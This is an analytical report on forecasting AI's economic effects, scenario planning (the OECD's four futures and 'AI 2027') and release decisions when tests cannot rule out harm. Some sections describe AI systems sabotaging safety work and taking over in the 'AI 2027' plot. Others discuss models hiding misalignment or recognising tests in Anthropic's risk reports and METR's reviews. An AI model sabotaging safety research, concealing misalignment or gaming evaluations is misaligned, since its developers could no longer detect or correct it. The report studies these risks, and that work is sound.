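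Participants gave forecasts for the American economy overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Economists gave the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, a 14% chance on average. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP):

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
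|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to 18%, even when AI can do most jobs. Economists most often explained this by pointing to how slowly earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. An extra percentage point of growth a year still compounds, and by 2050 the economists' forecasts imply an economy 25% larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. With rapid progress, they expected median household income to reach $100,000 instead of about $93,000. But they also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth instead of 75%, and fewer adults to be in the labour force.

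### Where economists disagree

Cunningham had concluded that the disagreement over growth is "about the AI, not about the economics". To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and pooled the results. They then divided the total variance in growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
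| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

On this measure, nearly all the disagreement is about what AI will do to the economy. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%. But in both cases, the largest part of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Recessions, wars and elections would make growth hard to predict even if everyone knew how capable AI would be.

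The result has several weaknesses. Two people could picture quite different machines under "rapid" progress, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because participants' written explanations described fairly similar machines. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, though the economists' median forecasts for each suggest that separating them would move only about 3% of the variance. Finally, the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates.

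More fundamentally, the share that depends on AI progress is small because these economists expect AI progress to make little difference. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds one percentage point to growth, the variance between scenarios is

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12

The total variance is 1.49², or about 2.2, so the variance between scenarios is about 5% of the total, in line with the study. If rapid progress added ten points instead, the variance between scenarios would be 12, or 85% of the new total. Cunningham compared published models with results of up to 30% growth, while Karger and colleagues compared economists who mostly expected 2% to 5%. Both conclusions may be right for the forecasts they cover.

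### How much knowledge of model internals would help

The same figures give a rough limit on how much better knowledge of AI systems could improve growth forecasts. If interpretability research advanced so far that everyone knew today whether AI progress by 2030 would be rapid, this would on average remove 5.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts and reduce the typical error from 1.49 percentage points to 1.46. If the economists learned that progress would be rapid, they would become less certain about growth, with a standard deviation of 1.98 points.

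Real interpretability research would help less than that, because the pace of progress also depends on money, chips and new ideas. Knowledge of internals could still reduce some uncertainty about AI's effects. Unreliable output was one likely cause of the slowdown in METR's first trial, and a company that could predict when a model would fail could give it more work. But the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects also mattered, and studying the model's weights would not reveal either. Forecasters would probably learn more from better workplace trials and better data on which firms use AI and what they use it for.

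The exception is the small chance of explosive growth, which in models of full automation depends almost entirely on whether machines can learn the last few tasks, including scientific research. A theory of learning that could show whether machines can learn every task would change these forecasts far more than another year of productivity statistics.

Growth is also an incomplete measure of benefit. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a diagnosis, GDP may not rise. Thirteen of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's review do not discuss how much value users get beyond what they pay.

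### The evidence up to late 2026

AI is already raising American GDP, but so far mainly through companies' spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About a percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American output, so this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

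The simulation leaves out any gains in productivity, so it tests none of the forecasts above. An investment boom can raise GDP before it makes the economy more productive, as building railways would before any trains ran. Furman believes AI has begun to make the economy more productive but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year if the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared.

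Other economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity yet. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford economist's view that the gains from AI had started to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found only small effects. It suggests that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes older than generative AI, and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports interviews with two economists. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no AI effect and calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. Furman thought AI might have added a total of half a percentage point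 to productivity since 2019, and expected future growth of about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

If Furman's estimate of half a point is right, Acemoglu's forecast looks too low, since AI would already have delivered a large part of the gain he expected by the mid-2030s. But the estimate is one economist's rough judgement, and the Federal Reserve paper gives it little support. In Goldman Sachs's later forecast, measurable effects start in 2027, so it cannot be tested yet. Growth so far has been far below the forecasts of 18% or 30%, but those are also for later years.

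Optimists explain the weak figures with the "J-curve", which is illustrated in Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When firms adopt a major technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation that the statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Furman told Yicai that some firms are in this position now, while perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. The idea is plausible, but it makes the optimists' forecasts hard to test, because low productivity today is what we would see whether or not a boom is coming. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should say by what year productivity has to rise for the forecast to be right.

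## Writing scenarios: the OECD's four futures for 2030 and "AI 2027"

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from almost no extra growth to 30% a year, so a government that plans around any one of them may well be preparing for the wrong future. Scenario analysis lets it test its plans against several futures. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published four broad scenarios for 2030 without giving any of them a probability. *AI 2027*, published ten months earlier, describes a single sequence of events with dates and comes with a quantitative model.

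### How the OECD built its scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) considered several questions on which AI progress seems to depend: whether larger models will keep improving, whether training that works in mathematics and programming will also work where no computer can check the answer, whether models will learn to retain new skills after release, and whether chips, power, data or money will run short. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and combined different answers into four scenarios. To make these concrete, they extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030 under four assumptions about how long the horizons take to double.

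| Scenario | What would bring it about | Historical parallel | Doubling time | Software task AI completes half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods hit limits, or investment collapses | Speed of passenger aircraft since 1960 | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Current methods mature and bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
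| Progress continues | Larger training runs or new methods keep paying off | Moore's law for computer chips | Constant at 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Breakthroughs, and AI that helps to build better AI | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues count a day as 24 hours of work, so "2 days" is a little over a normal working week and "24 days" is about 14 working weeks.

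The scenarios also cover much more than software. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, including creativity, social interaction and handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems were at 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, they stay at those levels, and if it accelerates, they reach 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots. Since abilities may not advance together, each scenario has variants. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but cannot retain what they learn on the job.

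AI could also end up with similar abilities for different reasons. Progress might stall because investors lose interest, or for technical reasons while investment stays high and the public is keen to use AI. A finance ministry would want to prepare quite differently for each case.

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. This puts the question at the fourth of Walker and colleagues' five levels of uncertainty, where analysts can list futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. However, the experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected abilities by 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, though they accepted that a much wider range was possible. Four scenarios of equal length don't convey this expectation, and a hurried reader may well give each a 25% chance.

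### The OECD scenarios a year later

The evidence in the OECD study runs to October 2025. By November 2026, leading agents could reportedly complete software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. That is ten times the figure for 2030 in the stalled scenario, where the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. AI can no longer plateau at the 2025 level, but it may still plateau at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then stop.

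Software progress has been faster than even the fastest of the four curves. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 11 hours by November 2026. GPT-5's horizon is longer on METR's newer set of tasks, but starting from that figure raises the projection to only about 17 hours.

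The study's range of scenarios was too low for software, and its lowest scenario was out of date within a year of publication. This does not show that the accelerating scenario has come true overall, because programming is among the abilities that have improved fastest and METR's tasks do not measure progress in robotics or social skills. Leaving out probabilities did not protect Hobbs and colleagues from error, because a list of plausible futures is also a kind of forecast.

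### The story in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland summarises the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Through 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at programming and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it comes close to automating all coding at the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, and China steals the model's weights. AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Researchers find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety work, an employee leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

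The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing because China is only months behind. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, gain control of the economy and government, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works, although the company had too little time to be sure that it would.

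Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Choosing the likeliest event at each step would not have achieved this. Suppose that every month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The likeliest outcome for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

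A scenario in which only likely events happen each month would therefore be unrealistically calm, so the team added some dramatic events. Lifland now thinks they should probably have added more.

### The model behind the date

Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of the company's computing power. In the "AI 2027" story, this happens in early 2027.

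Their first method extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons:

1. Start with the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's is 1.5 months.
3. Choose a doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months, and a shape for the curve. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.
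4. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and allow for AI's growing help with research.

A program then draws values at random from the range for each quantity, over and over, to produce a spread of dates.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

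d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. When d is 4.5, this never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The table leaves out the fourth step and counts 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with constant doublings | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
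| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

The choice of a required horizon changes the date by up to five years with constant doublings, but by only a year on the accelerating curve.

The second method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best humans in about 2026. It then adds time for what the test leaves out, such as huge codebases, vague instructions and several connected projects. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The model shortens this total because AI speeds up the research. The largest gap, 18 months, is for longer tasks, and Lifland and Jurkovic calculated it from time horizons, so the two methods are not fully independent.

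Lifland's median date was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. He settled on 2030 after allowing for wars, recessions and mistakes in the model. Jurkovic chose 2028, and a group of three professional forecasters chose 2033.

So the title's date was not the median forecast of anyone in that exercise. A critic made this point in *Comments on AI 2027*, and one of the story's authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median because the later possibilities are spread over decades. The date did not come from the timelines model either. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland told AXRP that changing the year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the model was mainly a way to explain the team's reasoning.

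### Criticism of the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the program behind these dates, which has only about 300 lines of code. titotal is a computational physicist and the same blogger who questioned estimates of existential risk. The critique's main target, as the sympathetic response *The practical value of flawed models* explains, is the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve does so within 45 months whether AI starts with a 15-minute or a one-second horizon, so the measured starting point hardly matters. titotal particularly objects to people basing life decisions on such a model.

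Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the curve. The doubling time had been shorter since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. They also suggested that going from one-day projects to two-day projects takes more additional skill than going from one month to two. Both are reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't support any particular rate. The OECD study also assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". By their calculation, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

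Lifland revised the model after receiving comments, and the medians of the two methods moved to 2029 and 2030. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. A later correction fixed an error in how the program calculated the growth of AI's help with research. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, progress halfway should be 1.87 times as fast, but the program used 3.06. The error had made the median date about nine months too early.

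Lifland's main defence was that the model was the least bad one available and that publishing it let others find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. The point about publication is a good one, since nobody could have reviewed a hidden intuition line by line. But the least bad model may still not be good enough to rely on, and AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story, conceded much of this in a summer 2026 update, which described "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon full automation requires, and different views about the curve lead to very different dates.

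The group now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI automates coding. That takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This avoids the problem of infinite horizons, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13. Staff surveys are weak evidence because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

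### Later dates, then earlier ones

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The milestone is now slightly easier than the superhuman coder, requiring only that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both men assumed faster doubling because of METR's new measurements. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that reduction alone makes the date about six months earlier. The summer update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

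In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the *AI 2027* team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such coverage contained substantial errors. Their forecasts had moved later, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. They had invited the confusion by putting 2027 in the scenario's title.

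### Checking the story against events

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The report's estimate of the pace is 58% to 66% when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions. One clear miss was the story's prediction of an 85% score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs.

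By the summer, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from the group dropping the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group also noted errors that have little to do with pace. China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national project, as it does in the story's chapter for mid-2026. The largest error was predicting a rise in public attention to AI, when a survey showed none. But the story put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, close to the gap of about seven months that the group found.

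The model's central trend has fit the data well so far. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, an 80% horizon that doubles every 4.5 months reaches about 5 hours by November 2026, while one that follows the accelerating curve reaches 12 hours. METR's latest results imply a horizon of 7 to 10 hours, so the data do not yet show which curve is right. But the story's date looks much too early. Jurkovic's requirement is 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. Even if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it reportedly does now, it would not reach 250 hours until about spring 2028, and it would take much longer to meet Lifland's original requirement.

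These checks cover the least disputed part of the story, since many people expected AI to improve at programming through 2026. The controversial claims are that coding automation will lead to superintelligence within a year and that the resulting systems will turn against their makers. The predicted dates for both are still in the future. The group has also clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments intervene and the dates pass, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

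### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, a 30% chance that China then steals the model, and a 15% chance that the systems have the particular goals the story gives them. The chance of all three is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.9%

The first two figures are invented, but Lifland recalled that the team gave those goals a probability of 10% or 20%.

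Readers tend to judge a more detailed scenario more likely, because details make a chain of events easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. The first group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The second estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario could not be more likely than the first group's, because it included the same break in relations.

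Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and counted this as an advantage. It can be one for readers who had dismissed the subject because they couldn't picture it, but vividness doesn't make the events more likely. Someone who wants to use *AI 2027* as a forecast should estimate the probability of a broader event, such as any loss of control over AI by 2035, separately from the plot. The second ending helps a little, since the team added it partly to avoid seeming too sure of the first.

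### Using scenarios to test a plan

Scenarios are more useful for finding out where a plan fails. While writing the hopeful ending, Lifland's team tried to write a version that would still end well if making the AI systems safe took longer than two or three months. It struggled to make one seem realistic, because a longer delay needed unlikely cooperation between rival countries. This difficulty is evidence against a plan to race ahead and slow down when warning signs appear, though it shows only what a few writers could imagine. The group has since turned to proposing policy, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan, published in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

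Governments write scenarios for the same purpose, and the second International AI Safety Report drew on the OECD's. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Within these groups, the scenarios differ in adoption, the effect on jobs and cooperation between countries. They are more useful than the OECD's four for testing a jobs policy, because the OECD's describe what AI can do but mostly don't specify its effects on society.

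Robust decision-making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, turns this kind of testing into a procedure. Analysts list the available plans, work out how each would perform in many possible futures, and look for the conditions under which the most promising plan fails. They then improve the plan and test it again. One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's loss in a given future and the loss of the best plan for that future. A cautious planner may choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

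Suppose a government is considering three plans for dealing with dangerous AI abilities. It can wait for clear evidence of harm, restrict development now, or monitor AI closely and commit to restrictions that take effect when test results pass agreed thresholds. The table gives invented losses for each plan in the OECD's four scenarios, with regrets in brackets.

| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Maximum regret |
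|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 6 (3) | 20 (15) | 15 |
| Monitor with agreed triggers | 3 (3) | 2 (1) | 3 (0) | 8 (3) | 3 |
| Restrict now | 8 (8) | 6 (5) | 4 (1) | 5 (0) | 8 |

Monitoring is the best plan in only one of the four scenarios, but in the other three it is not much worse than the best plan. Waiting is the best plan if progress stalls, but it would be disastrous if progress accelerated.

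The table also shows how much the government needs to know about probabilities. Let p be the probability that progress accelerates, and suppose the other three scenarios are equally likely. The expected losses are then

- wait: 7(1 − p)/3 + 20p
- monitor: 8(1 − p)/3 + 8p
- restrict: 6(1 − p) + 5p

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 3% and 53%. The economists who gave rapid progress a 14% chance would choose monitoring, and so would someone who thought the chance was 50%. The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do.

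If we drop the stalled scenario, which is now outdated, and treat "slows" and "continues" as equally likely, monitoring is better than waiting at every value of p, and restriction becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 45%. With the stalled scenario included, the case for acting is weaker and the threshold for restriction is higher.

### When the real future is not in the table

These results depend on the losses as well as the probabilities, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about both. The most doubtful entry is the loss of 8 for monitoring when progress accelerates, because it assumes that the triggers work in time. By May 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a trigger set at 30 hours might have gone off late or not at all. If the loss were above 13 instead of 8, monitoring would have a larger maximum regret than restriction.

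A planner can test a doubtful number by changing it, but can't test a plan against a future that nobody has listed. Suppose that AI advances mostly inside companies, which use their best systems privately while the public versions improve slowly, and the monitoring programme detects nothing alarming until it is too late. In this fifth scenario, the loss might be 20 for waiting, 6 for restriction, and 22 for monitoring, which costs money and gives false reassurance. The maximum regret for monitoring would then rise from 3 to 16, and monitoring would go from the best of the three plans to the worst.

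The original table would not have shown the government this. The expected losses would not have helped either, because the calculation assigns no probability to anything outside the listed scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues say that their set of scenarios is not exhaustive.

Planners can ask critics to invent futures in which the favoured plan fails, and they can prefer plans that are easy to reverse. Someone still has to judge which futures are likely enough to include, because maximum regret ignores probability. One far-fetched scenario in which restriction causes a catastrophe would be enough to rule restriction out.

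## Deciding on release when tests cannot rule out harm

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, before anyone knows how people will use it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this decision with models that might have been able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Their tests neither proved that the models could do this nor ruled it out. Both released the models with stronger safeguards than they had used before.

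### The rule behind the 2025 releases

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. The threshold at issue in May 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says its stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, applies to any model that has reached the threshold or that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter standard. It had not settled the question for Claude Opus 4, because test results had improved so much that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

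The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic aimed them at long, connected sequences of help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing these measures before any model required them. It could remove or adjust them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

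OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. It classed the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do so and called the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

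### How the rule differs from an estimate of risk

Neither company needed a probability to apply its rule. To see why, let q be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, D the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Someone weighing costs against benefits would use the safeguards when qD is greater than C, or

q > C / D

If the safeguards would prevent 100 times as much harm as they cost, they are worth using whenever q is above 1%. The company therefore only has to judge whether q is below 1%, which is roughly what "ruling out" means here. It doesn't need to know whether q is 5% or 60%, because the decision is the same.

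The cut-off depends on the response. Keeping a model off the market costs far more than adding a filter, and if that cost were half the harm prevented, q would have to exceed 50% to justify it. Inconclusive tests can therefore justify a filter but not keeping the model off the market.

A precautionary rule also makes the company bear the consequences of weak testing. Suppose ten novices attempt a task with a model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 25%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time, so the test can't exclude a rate that high. Excluding a rate of 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. A company that waits for proof of danger before tightening safeguards gains from running small tests, because they seldom prove anything. Under a precautionary rule, the same small test leaves the company with stricter safeguards.

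But a model can cross a threshold without posing a high risk, because the threshold concerns only what the model can do. The risk also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse it, what else they would need and who might stop them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for the automation of research and development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

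### What experts estimated for biological weapons

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did put numbers on the biological risk. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work. The main question was how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then answered again under 13 different assumptions about what language models could do, and under some assumptions about safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

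| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers followed a similar pattern. The safeguards in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the row above, but no company could put them all in place alone. They include protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and a requirement that developers of leading models keep the weights private. Major economies would also have to make sellers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. Because the estimate covers all these measures together, it can't show how much Anthropic's or OpenAI's own safeguards achieved.

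Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Models had probably also come to perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats, another of the listed abilities.

If the forecasts are taken literally, this discovery should have raised the overall estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. A consistent forecaster who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability must think the ability has at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%.

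A sensible expert who had pictured a model passing the test in 2032 may have imagined a system that was much more capable in every other way, and might conclude from the early pass that the test is a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that nobody can say confidently whether AI increases biological risk without both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way of testing that account. A troubleshooting test covers only part of such an account, because a novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

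So the study doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Its finding about timing is better supported and more useful to anyone deciding on a release. A company that had waited to add safeguards until most experts expected this ability would have been at least five years late.

### METR's review of a "low" rating

Anthropic also assesses the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. The company published a report on its more recent models in August 2026, and a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

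Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the case for this rating from eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, showing up across all of a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". It supports this last claim with four kinds of evidence:

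- experience with earlier models;
- experience with training processes that the company designed adversarially;
- the particular processes it used to train these models;
- its alignment tests.

Anthropic thinks each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If the failures are independent, all four will miss it about 1% of the time, but if a single cause makes them all fail, the figure stays at 33%. A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested could be such a cause, since it might help the model pass the alignment tests and might have helped its predecessors pass them too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

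METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July 2026 was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

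The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but accepted little of its argument. Something similar had happened in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous report, which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a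 major field of research. That was a reasonable way to judge the risk in May, but Anthropic had none of this evidence when it decided to release the model.

### Why an argument from inability expires

METR's argument is one from inability: the model can't cause the catastrophe because it can't do the things the catastrophe requires. Its great advantage is that it works without any knowledge of what the model would try to do. Suppose that a catastrophe needs a model that is able to cause it, that is misaligned in the relevant way, and that gets past the safeguards. The risk is then

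P(able) × P(misaligned, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

In the invented example below, the probability of misalignment could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the safeguards could fail anywhere from 10% to 50% of the time.

| Probability that the model is able | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 22.5% |

In the first row, ignorance about the model's internals hardly matters, because the risk is small whatever the other two figures are. In the last row, the same ignorance means the risk could be anywhere from a level many people would accept to one almost nobody would. The developer's knowledge is the same in both rows, but its models have improved.

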